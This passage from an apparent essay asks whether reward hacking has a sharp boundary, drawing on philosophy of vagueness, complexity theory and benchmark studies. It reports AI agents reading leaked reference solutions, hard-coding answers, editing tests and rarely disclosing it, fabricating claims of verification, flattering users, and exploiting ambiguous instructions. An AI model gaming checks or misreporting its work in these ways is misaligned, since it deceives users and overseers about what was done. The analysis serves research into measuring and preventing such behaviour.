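Cheating rises with difficulty, from 4% to 9%, if only rewriting the script counts as an exploit, but falls from 24% to 17% if copying from the example counts too. Perhaps fewer agents copy from the example on the hard task because it is less help there. An experimenter who had planted the example as bait would know which figures to report, but one who had left it there by accident would have to decide what agents were allowed to do with it.

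Even when experimenters plant the loophole themselves, the model may draw the line somewhere else. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the Wordle prompt gave the agent access to a set of files without specifying which ones it was allowed to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a bug that revealed letters of the secret word and decided not to use it because that would break the rules of the game. It then kept investigating where the game stored the secret word. The experimenters counted both the bug and the solution file as exploits, but the model seems to have considered only the bug off limits.

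A planted loophole can show that the hardness comparison fails, but not that it holds. C(E), the effort required by the easiest exploit, can't be higher than the effort required by the planted one. If using the planted loophole takes 10 tool calls and the easiest honest solution takes 20, the comparison fails whatever other exploits exist. If the planted loophole takes 40 calls, the comparison could still fail, because there may be an exploit that takes 5 and that nobody thought to look for. To show that the comparison holds, the designer would have to know that every accepted output that takes 20 calls or fewer is an intended solution, and a planted loophole doesn't provide that information.

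Wang and colleagues tried to find loopholes without being told about them. They sorted a model's responses into two groups by how early it could have collected its reward, then asked another AI to describe how the groups differed. The second AI correctly identified the problem ID as the source of the leaked answers. A designer could use the same method to find shortcuts that nobody had planted, but would then have to decide whether each one was legitimate. That decision is easy for copying a leaked answer, which is clearly a hack. It would be harder if the method revealed that a system saved effort on research reports by reusing a standard experimental design, which might be cheating or just good practice.

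Experimenters can plant loopholes in research-like tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put known shortcuts into machine-learning tasks with artificial data and judged that seven leading agents had hacked in 57.1% of runs. For the drug question in the earlier example, a designer could leave a file of fabricated readings in the system's folder and count how many reports used them. This would give a rate for one kind of fabrication, and perhaps an estimate of how hard it is. But the easiest report in that example presented only the best of twenty genuine runs. It would not use the planted file, so the experiment would record it as honest even though no one had decided that it was.

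## Why do "do useful research" and "help the user" lack a clear line?

People can disagree about whether the report that presents the best of twenty genuine runs is acceptable, because the client never said enough to settle it. DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty in a much simpler task. The designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. Lifting the block and placing it is difficult, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

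Krakovna and colleagues put this flip on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's Move 37. Both were unexpected ways to do well on the stated objective. The flip was unwelcome and Move 37 was brilliant, but Krakovna and colleagues wrote that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

Nobody can list what useful research requires. The two ends of the spectrum, by contrast, are easy to label. Anyone can see that the red block is not on the blue one, and the rules of Go determine who has won. The Lego designers could also write down the requirements they had left out, such as that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face.

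The label also depends on the designer's goal. The flip won't please someone who wants the blocks stacked, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it may please someone testing a learning algorithm, since it shows that the algorithm can find a way to score.

### Surprise, novelty and effort

If surprise were the test, Move 37 would be an exploit and a table of stored answers, which surprises nobody any more, would not.

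Asking for novelty has a similar problem. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) gave language models objectives that were difficult or impossible to reach by the intended means. Adding "creative" to the prompt could greatly change how readily a model exploited weaknesses in the system. A client who asks for original research may therefore get both more good ideas and more exploits.

Low effort is no better as a test, and people who write instructions for AI judges now guard against using it. The judge prompt in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) counts a correct solution as a pass even if the task was easy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* counts an answer as a hack if it exploits the stated metric in a way the requester "would clearly not want", and a mediocre answer that genuinely does the task is not a hack.

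That seems like the right standard, but the judge still has to work out what the requester wants. The word "clearly" also means that no doubtful answer counts as a hack. This is sensible for someone who is counting hacks and wants few false alarms, but in a comparison of how hard exploits and intended solutions are, it amounts to choosing the lenient labelling.

### From fabrication to an elegant shortcut

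Suppose a client asks whether a drug works and expects a new trial. The table lists four things a system might do, roughly from worst to best.

| What the system does | Why it could be an exploit | Why it could be what the client meant |
|---|---|---|
| Invents patient records | The evidence is false | No good reason |
| Reports the best of 20 analyses | The result looks stronger than it is | The client wanted a promising lead to follow up |
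| Repeats a known trial at a slightly different dose | It adds almost nothing | A regulator needs figures for that dose |
| Answers the question from three old trials | The client asked for a new one | The answer is just as good and arrives sooner |

The middle two are debatable because nothing in them is false. Whether they are exploits depends on what the client already knows and will do with the result, and the report may show neither. Selective reporting also comes in degrees. Most researchers would drop a run if the freezer had failed overnight, some would drop one because a technician seemed careless, and a few would drop nineteen because the results were disappointing.

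The same problem arises in machine-learning research. Agents in *BAITBENCH* could log their experiments and mark the ones they were keeping. If we pick one run that the judges labelled as hacking and one that they did not, from the same model and kind of task, the hacking run has more experiments marked "keep" about 76% of the time. But people also ordinarily develop models by keeping whatever improves the score. In the benchmark's no-signal task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and in all of them the evidence came from the course of the run, not from anything directly visible in the code. A client who received only the finished work would have had little evidence of the hacking.

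Even fabrication can cause disagreement about labels. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to read an article listing works of art but got only the introduction. The agent then claimed that a work was number 17 on the list, that it had verified everything, and that the work hung in "Gallery 619". The auditors thought this was probably fabrication and that the agent had not earned its pass. They did not count it as reward hacking because they could not show that the agent targeted a weakness in the grading. Under NIST's view, which ignores the model's intent, the agent's behavior would be an exploit.

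### When experts share a mistake

Having a panel of experts label the disputable cases may not be enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why, placing research tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Success on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, is harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree.

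Fuzziness alone is not always a problem. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes something one. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. A panel of them would probably have agreed, wrongly, on which reports about light were sound.

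Training can make such shared mistakes more common in the work that reviewers approve. Suppose a system's draft reports contain 100 arithmetic slips and 100 unjustified assumptions that its reviewers also make. The reviewers catch 90% of the slips and 20% of the assumptions, so 80 of the 90 errors they miss are assumptions. Training that rewards whatever the reviewers approve would then strongly discourage the slips but barely discourage the assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

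They also describe how a report can mislead even when every paper it cites is correct. Suppose ten papers each suggest that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance is at least 5%. A report that gave the first figure in the second case would be badly overconfident, but experts could argue for a long time about how independent the papers were. Until they agreed, they could not say whether the report had done what the client asked.

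Bowkis and colleagues doubt that crisp tasks separate neatly from other tasks, which would make it hard to confine the hardness comparison to crisp tasks and leave the rest to people. For example, someone who automates the search for a model's bad behaviour still has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

### Satisfying preferences or changing them

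Another difficulty with "help the user" is that the system can change what the user wants. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI system that directs traffic and is rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences. It can give people useful directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between them.

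Suppose someone asks for directions to a restaurant 50 minutes across town, and the system mentions a similar one ten minutes away. The user goes to the closer one, enjoys the meal and gives the system the top rating. Most people would call this good advice. If the system does the same thing every week for a year, the user may stop thinking of the other side of town as somewhere to eat. The system's job is now easier, and the user is still satisfied. No single suggestion was obviously manipulative, and asking the user won't settle whether the system helped or manipulated them, because it has helped to shape the preferences behind their answer.

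A designer could judge a system by the user's preferences at the start, as voting theorists do, but then a system that introduced someone to a new kind of music would count as failing them. Judging it by the user's preferences at the end would reward the system for making users easy to please.

Flattery is a more familiar case. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned from human ratings to be agreeable, and goes along with ambiguous requests instead of pushing back. The extreme cases are clear, but in others, whether a reply helps depends on the user. If someone shares their first short story, the system might praise the dialogue and mention only one of the story's twelve faults. A nervous beginner may learn more from this reply than from a list of all twelve, and will probably rate it higher too, but it would be useless to a novelist with a deadline.

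Engagement is similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes algorithms that greatly increase the time people spend on a platform while spreading misinformation and radicalising users. Few designers would say they intended this. But people also spend longer with a music service because it plays songs they love, so time spent doesn't distinguish this from the harmful case.

### Whose intention counts?

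So far, "the intended result" has meant what the designer wanted, but several people may have intentions for the same task. Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for help with a homework problem. The easiest reply is just the answer, and the student gives it a thumbs-up. A good hint takes more work because the system has to find out where the student is stuck.

The student wants the bare answer tonight, but after failing the exam may wish the tutor had given a hint. The company that built the tutor may have wanted students to learn, which would agree with the student's later view, or to renew their subscriptions, in which case it may not mind the bare answer. The bare answer is the easiest output that gets accepted, so with the same tutor, exploits are harder than the intended solution if tonight's wishes count, but not if the student's later judgement does.

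Definitions of reward hacking often don't specify whose intentions count. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a hack as a high-scoring action that is unintended by a model's "developers or users". When the student wants the answer and the company wants the student to learn, giving the answer is a hack if only one of them has to object, but not if both do.

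One of its experiments shows how to measure bad behaviour without deciding whether each instance was a trick or a lapse. A model works in customer service for a startup and is told to end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. Some simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. The score is how much more often the model omits the link with belligerent customers, so a model that omits it in 40% of those conversations and 10% of the friendly ones scores 30 percentage points. But a model that never sent the link would score zero, although the startup would get no ratings. The method works for comparing rates, but comparing the hardness of exploits and intended solutions requires a label for each output.

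Developers usually have good reasons to put their own intentions first, since they can write those intentions down and are responsible for the product. Doing so would give "help the user" a clearer line, but perhaps around a different goal. The student's later judgement seems closer to what "help" means, but somebody would have to predict that judgement before the student has taken the exam.

### Doubtful runs in recent agent tasks

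People who audited coding and engineering benchmarks in 2026 kept finding runs they could not confidently classify. These benchmarks have tests and written instructions, so their runs should be easier to label than advice.

In some of the eleven borderline cases that *OWE-Bench* set aside, agents took measurements with an edited copy of a checker, which an engineer might do while debugging. Another task asked for a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into 3D models. In ten runs, the program used the part's name to choose a stored copy of a public worked example, or a piece cut from one, and returned that. *OWE-Bench* counts these runs but calls them the least clear-cut of its 38 exploit attempts. Gemini 4 Argon has the most attempts of any model, 11, if they are included, but without them Beam 1.0 has the most, with 9 to Argon's 8.

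Four AI judges rated the same 2,272 runs on *Incident-Arena*'s suspicion scale. The table shows the share of runs that reached the scale's cut-offs for undesirable behaviour (0.3) and exploits (0.85).

| Judge | Flagged at 0.3 or above | Flagged at 0.85 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

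The judges agreed more on how to rank the runs than on which ones to flag as bad. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked the runs in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85, but put only 51% of them in the same category. For example, suppose one judge scores three runs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. The rankings are identical, but a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.35 would flag one run under the first judge's scores and all three under the second's. *Incident-Arena* does not treat the disagreement as evidence that any judge is more accurate than the others.

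Better evidence resolves some doubts. In *BenchShield* (2026), an AI judge that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It missed most real exploits and flagged most legitimate runs. The researchers had settled the labels with further evidence, such as the grader's source code and records of whether an attempt had affected the reward. More records would probably not settle whether an engineer may measure with an edited checker, since everyone already knows what the agent did.

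Agents can also be unsure where the line is, or persuade themselves that it is somewhere convenient. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks containing the task's reference solution and tests, as if leaked by accident. They included a note explaining what the files were for but not forbidding agents to open them. In one condition, they also warned agents in the prompt that the environment might allow an unintended solution and told them to avoid it.

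Under that warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the reference solution to a task and considered whether using it was an "unintended exploit", but later in the same run decided that reading and applying the file was "valid problem-solving, not circumvention". The warning may even have backfired, since Gemini opened the planted files in 59.8% of runs with it and 47.7% without it. When explicitly told not to read the folder, Gemini opened them in 16.3% of runs.

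Other models drew finer distinctions. Claude Opus 5, given no warning, read a test file that contained the full reference solution, then told the user and offered to redo the task without the file. In another task, where the prompt warned of a possible information leak, it consulted the reference solution for the method and argued that this was different from taking the answer. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, had already run the files and questioned whether running them was allowed. Roth and colleagues can count every access to the folder exactly, but a user who received the disclosure and the offer to start again might not feel cheated.

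People also disagree about looking things up. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team treats searching for an outside fix as a possible shortcut because it goes beyond the local debugging they intended. Agents retrieved actual solution files in 4.32% of runs, and those runs solved the problem 72% of the time, about 12 points above the baseline. The team reduces the reward when a run matches a high-risk pattern of this kind. *OWE-Bench* allows agents to reuse public methods. Both policies are reasonable, and most human programmers look up fixes every day.

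### Would it work on unseen inputs?

One proposed rule uses a test that is more objective than anyone's wishes. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a written policy that defines an approach as reward hacking if it would fail on inputs the agent has not seen, or under a different evaluation setup. The rule works very well for the sorting task, where the table of stored answers fails on the eleventh list.

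On harder programming tasks, someone has to decide how much failure is too much. *EvilGenie* has a category for "heuristic" programs, such as one that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. On 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of runs and wrote heuristic programs in 20.7%, many of which failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues call the heuristic programs misaligned but not reward hacking, and accept that some might be an honest best effort. The unseen-inputs rule would count them all as hacks, raising the hacking rate to 22.8%. Three of them also passed the hidden tests, so the rule would catch those only if someone thought of harder inputs.

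Engineering work has no natural threshold either. In *OWE-Bench*, scores averaged 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the ones the agents could see, though only 1.3% of runs contained an exploit attempt. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden workloads. Some hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, for instance by coming from machines the agent had never seen. Whether a solution should work on those machines depends on what the client wanted it for.

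The rule is also sometimes too lenient. A copied reference solution is correct and so works on every unseen input, but Roth and colleagues count opening the file as a hack. Gomez's policy therefore has a separate list of forbidden acts, including changing the tests, and the list can conflict with the rule. In the main experiment, agents edited the test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of these they also submitted a correct solution. The tests in these tasks were known to be faulty. For example, a problem might accept any valid answer while its test accepted only one. An agent that changed the test and solved the problem had written a program that would work on unseen inputs, but had also broken the list's ban on changing tests.

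Gomez counts all 95 edits as hacks but also publishes the figures needed to judge by outcome instead. Before any intervention, 23.6% of runs count as hacks, or about 15% if edits that came with correct solutions are left out. Judging by the act has clear advantages, because a program can detect the edit and Gomez could fix the definition in advance. It also catches concealment, since agents disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 submitted answers. But an employee who repaired a broken test and told nobody would probably get a reminder about procedure, not an accusation of fraud.

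For research, it isn't clear what an unseen input would be, but it might be new data on the same question. Suppose researchers test 1,000 useless drugs honestly, once each, with a 5% chance of a false success. About 50 drugs will appear to work, and the rule would count most of those honest reports as hacks because their results would fail on new data. It would also clear a report that presented the best of twenty runs if the drug happened to work, since new data would support the conclusion. The label would depend on whether the drug works as much as on what the researcher did.

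An unseen input might instead be another research question. But presenting only the best of twenty runs will satisfy an inattentive expert on almost any question, just as flattery pleases many different users. If "works" means passing the check, these approaches generalise very well, so they are not hacks. If it means giving people what they wanted, we have to know what they wanted before we can apply the rule.

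Advice has the opposite problem, because good advice often should not generalise. "Take the job in Leeds" may be right for someone whose parents live there and wrong for nearly everybody else. The system's method of giving advice should still work for other people, but testing that requires someone to judge whether each of them received good advice.

Developers who train systems on open-ended answers often use a second judge in place of hidden tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers to unfamiliar questions with both the AI judge used in training and a stronger one from another model family. If the first judge's average rises from 70 to 90 while the other's stays at 70, the system has probably learned to please the first judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this widening gap, so the gap is a useful warning sign during training. It is much less informative about a single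 answer, and the paper acknowledges that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". If both judges reward flattery, a system that becomes more flattering will raise both scores and no gap will appear.

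## Is the line unknown, or is there none?

When experts and AI judges can't agree on a label, there may be a right label that nobody can find, or there may be no right label. If a right label exists, the question of whether exploits are harder than the intended solution has an answer, even if no designer can check it; otherwise, it may not have one. Philosophers have long had a similar debate about whether vague words such as "heap" and "bald" have sharp boundaries that nobody can find or no sharp boundaries.

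### One more missing run

The *sorites paradox* takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap either, nor do three, nor, eventually, do a million. Every step looks sound, but the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC.

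The same argument applies to research. Suppose a system tests a drug in twenty runs and omits some of the least convincing ones from its report. Omitting none is acceptable, and omitting one more never seems enough to turn honest work into an exploit. Yet omitting nineteen produces the best-of-twenty report again, which is close to fraud in a drug trial.

To see how this affects the hardness comparison, suppose that informed people accept up to three omissions, reject ten or more, and hesitate or disagree about four to nine. Each omission saves the system an hour because the remaining results take less work to make convincing. A report with no omissions takes 31 hours, and one with nineteen takes 12. The expert who checks the reports notices if more than seven runs are missing, so the easiest report that passes leaves out seven and takes 24 hours. The only other reports that pass contain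 fabricated data and take 60 hours.

The comparison holds only if leaving out seven runs is acceptable, in which case it holds comfortably because every remaining exploit takes 60 hours. With those runs included, the easiest exploit takes 24 hours, less than any intended solution.

### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists believe that there is a last acceptable number of omissions. In *Précis of "Vagueness"*, the best-known defence of this view, Williamson (1997) argues that a vague statement about a borderline case is true or false, but that we cannot know which. On this view, removing one particular grain turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. This resolves the paradox by making one of its steps false, and it leaves ordinary logic intact. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that, on this view, people hesitate or contradict each other because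 they don't know where the boundary is. If two experts disagree about whether seven omissions are acceptable, they can't both be right, but neither could ever prove their answer.

Williamson explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. If someone knows that leaving out a certain number of runs is acceptable, then leaving out one more must be acceptable too. Otherwise they would be right only by luck, since they could easily have made the same judgement about the next case and been wrong. Suppose the last acceptable number is six. A person who approves a report with six omissions is correct but doesn't know that six is acceptable. At best, they can know that five is.

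In the example, seven omissions would then be one too many and the comparison would fail, but no audit could establish this. A designer could still assign probabilities to the line's position. If the last acceptable number is equally likely to be anything from three to nine, there is about a 43% chance that seven omissions are acceptable and the comparison holds.

Some philosophers doubt that such bets make sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just crossed the threshold of old age. An epistemicist can reply that anyone who bets against every possible threshold must lose one bet, even if nobody can say which.

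The main objection to epistemicism is that it's hard to see what would put a sharp line in any particular place. Williamson answers that the line depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. But nobody knows all those dispositions, or the rule that turns them into a boundary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we couldn't recognise the right rule if we came across it, because testing it would require already knowing the boundary.

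### True on every way of sharpening

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning, not in knowledge. As an example, Fine defines a number as "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, and there is no hidden fact about 14 to discover.

Fine's account is a form of *supervaluationism*. A vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, meaning every acceptable way of making its words completely precise. It is false if it is false on all of them, and neither true nor false otherwise. An acceptable sharpening can't change how the clear cases are classified. In the example, the last acceptable number of omissions can be anywhere from three to nine, which gives seven sharpenings. Seven omissions are acceptable on three of these and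 unacceptable on the other four, so the hardness comparison is neither true nor false.

The comparison would be true if a stricter expert noticed whenever more than two runs were missing. The easiest passing report would then leave out two runs, which every reasonable way of drawing the line allows. If the expert never noticed missing runs, the comparison would be false, because the easiest passing report would leave out nineteen, which no reasonable way of drawing the line allows.

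Fine also explains why a designer can't sharpen "intended" and "exploit" separately. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. Fine calls such links *penumbral connections*. In the same way, a report that leaves out seven runs can't be both an intended solution and an exploit, and if seven omissions are acceptable, so are six. Of the 64 ways to label the six borderline reports, only the seven sharpenings fit this order.

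One objection is that supervaluationists have to accept some strange statements. They count "There is a last acceptable number of omissions" as true, because it holds on every sharpening, but they can't truly say of any particular number that it is the last. They reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular number, and that they don't claim there is one.

A more serious problem for the hardness comparison is that "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague. Perhaps a very relaxed person could reasonably allow ten omissions. If so, a checker that lets ten through makes the comparison unsettled rather than false, and people could disagree about whether it is unsettled or false. Fine recognised this problem, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. A man with slightly less hair than a borderline case of baldness may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Supervaluationism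 therefore replaces one blurred line with two, one on each side of the unsettled cases. This is still progress, because cases far from both lines keep their labels.

### Intended to a degree

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "this report is an intended solution" is true to degree 1 for up to three omissions, and the degree falls by a seventh with each further omission, reaching 0 at ten. On a standard version of the theory, each step of the sorites in this range is then only about 86% true, so seven steps can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

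The degree theorist is certain that a report with seven omissions is intended to degree 3/7, or about 0.43. The epistemicist's bet gave the same figure, but as a probability. The epistemicist thinks the report is either fully intended or not intended at all, and gives a 43% chance that it is fully intended.

Most of the reports are partly intended solutions and partly exploits, so a yes-or-no comparison between the two no longer fits. The designer could instead ask how much work a system saves by moving away from what the client meant, and whether that saving is too tempting. The easiest fully intended report leaves out three runs and takes 28 hours. Leaving out seven saves four hours, but the degree to which the report counts as intended falls from 1 to 0.43.

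Critics ask what could make a value 0.43 rather than 0.44. A theory that was supposed to avoid one artificially sharp line now has infinitely many, and Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The usual rules for combining degrees also violate Fine's penumbral connections. They give an "and" sentence the lower of its two parts' values, so "this report is both an intended solution and an exploit" comes out 0.43 true when it should be plainly false. Some degree theorists, including Dorothy Edgington, use different rules to avoid this.

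The most damaging objection for open-ended goals is that outputs may not fall on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, where there may be no answer as to which is redder. Research reports are even harder to rank. Suppose one leaves out five runs and another repeats a known trial at a slightly different dose. It's hard to believe that one must be closer to what the client meant, let alone closer by a definite amount.

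### Kinds of output that nobody has seen

All three accounts concern cases that people can already describe. In 1945, the Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that a word can be clear for every familiar case and still have no settled application to a new one. He called this *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of someone who goes next door and sees a cat. If the animal later grew gigantic, or came back from the dead, would it still be a cat? They also discuss the word "mother", which caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg was always the one who carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, the word didn't settle which woman was the mother.

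Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. People can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres because they know height is the scale that needs a line, but they can't draw a line on a scale they haven't thought of.

Some philosophers dispute how far this goes. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold. They think nature fixes the boundary and scientists can discover it, so a strange new metal either is gold or isn't. This is plausible for gold but much less so for a category like useful research, because people sort reports by what they want to do with them.

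Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, raised a similar problem with a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a rule needs a core of settled cases, but that people keep inventing variants that fall outside it. Someone then has to take responsibility for a decision that the facts do not settle. Hart later applied Waismann's phrase "open texture" to law, although Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Waismann was describing the limits of concepts, while Hart was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness in legal rules.

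For a system that searches for new ways to pass a check, open texture is probably a bigger problem than the sorites. Suppose the designer has settled exactly how many runs a report may leave out. The system then builds a simulation of each patient from hospital records, gives the drug to the simulated patients and explains the method in its report. The report leaves out no runs, takes 10 hours and satisfies the expert. When the designer wrote the task, readings either came from a patient or were made up by somebody. The simulated readings came from no patient, but they may predict real patients' responses quite well.

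This is now the easiest accepted report, so the comparison depends on its label, and the earlier work on omissions is irrelevant. Such surprises are likely, because once the familiar shortcuts are closed, more of the remaining easy outputs are unfamiliar. Shapiro and Roberts list several ways for a community to deal with a new case, such as ruling on it or coining new terms like "gestational mother". But people have to encounter or imagine the case first, and a designer who wants assurance before training may not have done either.

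### What a designer can settle by deciding

The line may also be missing because the instruction is incomplete rather than vague. The client may have a definite view about omitted runs but not have mentioned it, in which case the designer can ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes a related distinction between borderline cases that further inquiry could settle and those that no inquiry could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, which will settle some cases. If the client has no view yet, they can form one, just as Fine could complete the rule for "nice" by deciding whether it applies to 13, 14 and 15.

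When the scale is known, a designer can also remove vagueness by setting a limit, such as at most three omissions. Fine regards such decisions as extending a word's meaning without changing it. But according to the encyclopedia, a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, and listeners will assume that the speaker is using the word in a special way. On either view, the limit gives the comparison a sharp line, but it also makes a report with four omissions an exploit, even if the client would have been happy with it.

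Disagreement over values is different because both sides may be precise. In the homework example, the student and the tutoring company can each label every reply confidently. The designer can settle the comparison by choosing whose labels to use, but that gives the student no reason to change their mind. Deciding therefore removes incompleteness, and vagueness on whatever scale the decision covers, but not disagreement.

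Bad results can also occur when the line is clear. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent, imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train breaks the rule. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks this is a better example than Hart's park because the passenger is asleep by any definition. The rule's wording and purpose are both clear, but they conflict. GenProg's empty list was a similar case, except that the tests allowed something they should have stopped. The designers only had to improve the tests, because they already knew that they didn't want an empty list.

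### Is the comparison well-posed?

A question is well-posed if it has an answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Once the designer has chosen whose intentions count, the answer depends on the account of vagueness:

- **Under epistemicism, yes.** The easiest accepted output is either an intended solution or an exploit, so the comparison is true or false. When that output is borderline, nobody can find out which.
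- **Under supervaluationism, sometimes.** The comparison is true or false if every acceptable sharpening gives the same result, and otherwise it has no answer.
- **Under degree theories, not as a yes-or-no question**, unless the easiest accepted output is fully intended or fully an exploit. A graded version is well-posed if a single scale ranks the outputs, which is doubtful for research.

The supervaluationist answer seems the most plausible for "do useful research". A client's few sentences of instruction are much more like Fine's rule for "nice" than like a word whose boundary millions of speakers might have fixed. Open texture limits all three answers, since a new kind of output may have no label until somebody decides on one.

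## Can the comparison work without a sharp line?

For a supervaluationist, the claim that exploits are harder than the intended solution is true if it holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line between them. A designer might therefore not have to choose a line, as long as they can set up the task so that exploits are harder wherever the line is acceptably drawn.

### Problems with an unlabelled middle

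Complexity theorists can already handle questions that have no required answer for some inputs. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) introduced *promise problems*, which have clear yes cases, clear no cases and a middle group that is neither. A program solves a promise problem if it is right about all the yes and no cases. On the middle group, it can give any answer or run forever. The name comes from the promise that the program will never be given a middle case.

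*On Promise Problems* (Goldreich, 2005) gives an example about logic circuits, which turn a string of bits into a single 0 or 1. A yes case is a circuit that outputs 1 for at least two-thirds of the possible strings, and a no case is one that outputs 0 for at least two-thirds. A program that tries 1,000 random strings and goes with the majority output will almost never misclassify either kind. Without the gap between yes and no cases, the program would also have to classify a circuit that outputs 1 for 50.1% of strings, and it would need about a million trials to be reasonably sure that the share was more than half.

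Even and colleagues needed the idea for public-key encryption. An attacker wants to read genuine encrypted messages and doesn't care about strings that no sender could have produced. If a definition of security counted those strings as "no" cases, an attacking program would also have to recognise them, which might be very hard. The system could then look secure even if genuine messages were easy to read. Labelling the cases in the middle just for completeness can therefore make a task look harder than it is.

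Even and colleagues call a promise problem NP-hard (at least as hard as every NP-complete problem) only if it stays NP-hard however someone fills in the answers it leaves unspecified. The claim that exploits are harder than the intended solution would be similarly robust if it held however people labelled the borderline outputs.

### Why leaving out the middle isn't enough

Comparing only the clear cases would be simpler, but it can miss the output that training favors. Among the five research reports, the fastest clear exploit was fabrication, which took 60 hours, and the fastest clearly intended solution was the sound small study, which took 20. By this comparison, the designer has made exploits harder than the intended solution. But a borderline report that presented only the best of 20 runs took 12 hours and satisfied the expert, so training would tend to produce that report instead of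 either clear case.

A promise makes sense when someone other than the program chooses the inputs. In the research task, the borderline cases are outputs, which the system chooses. If the designer requires nothing of borderline outputs, training will not discourage them, and the system will learn to produce one whenever that is the easiest way to pass.

Language models can find such gaps in what people say. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction from a user who wanted something else. In some cases the ambiguity was like that of "some", which suggests "not all" without strictly meaning it. The stronger models identified the ambiguity and used it to pursue the goal they had been given, often reasoning explicitly about the conflict. Because the experimenters supplied that goal, this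 is stronger evidence that models can exploit loopholes than that they are inclined to. Training could create that inclination if it rewards outputs that are easy to produce and still get accepted.

Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when one program uses another as a subroutine. If the subroutine solves only a promise problem, the main program may call it on a middle case and get an arbitrary answer. By convention, the main program must still reach the right result, whatever the subroutine returns.

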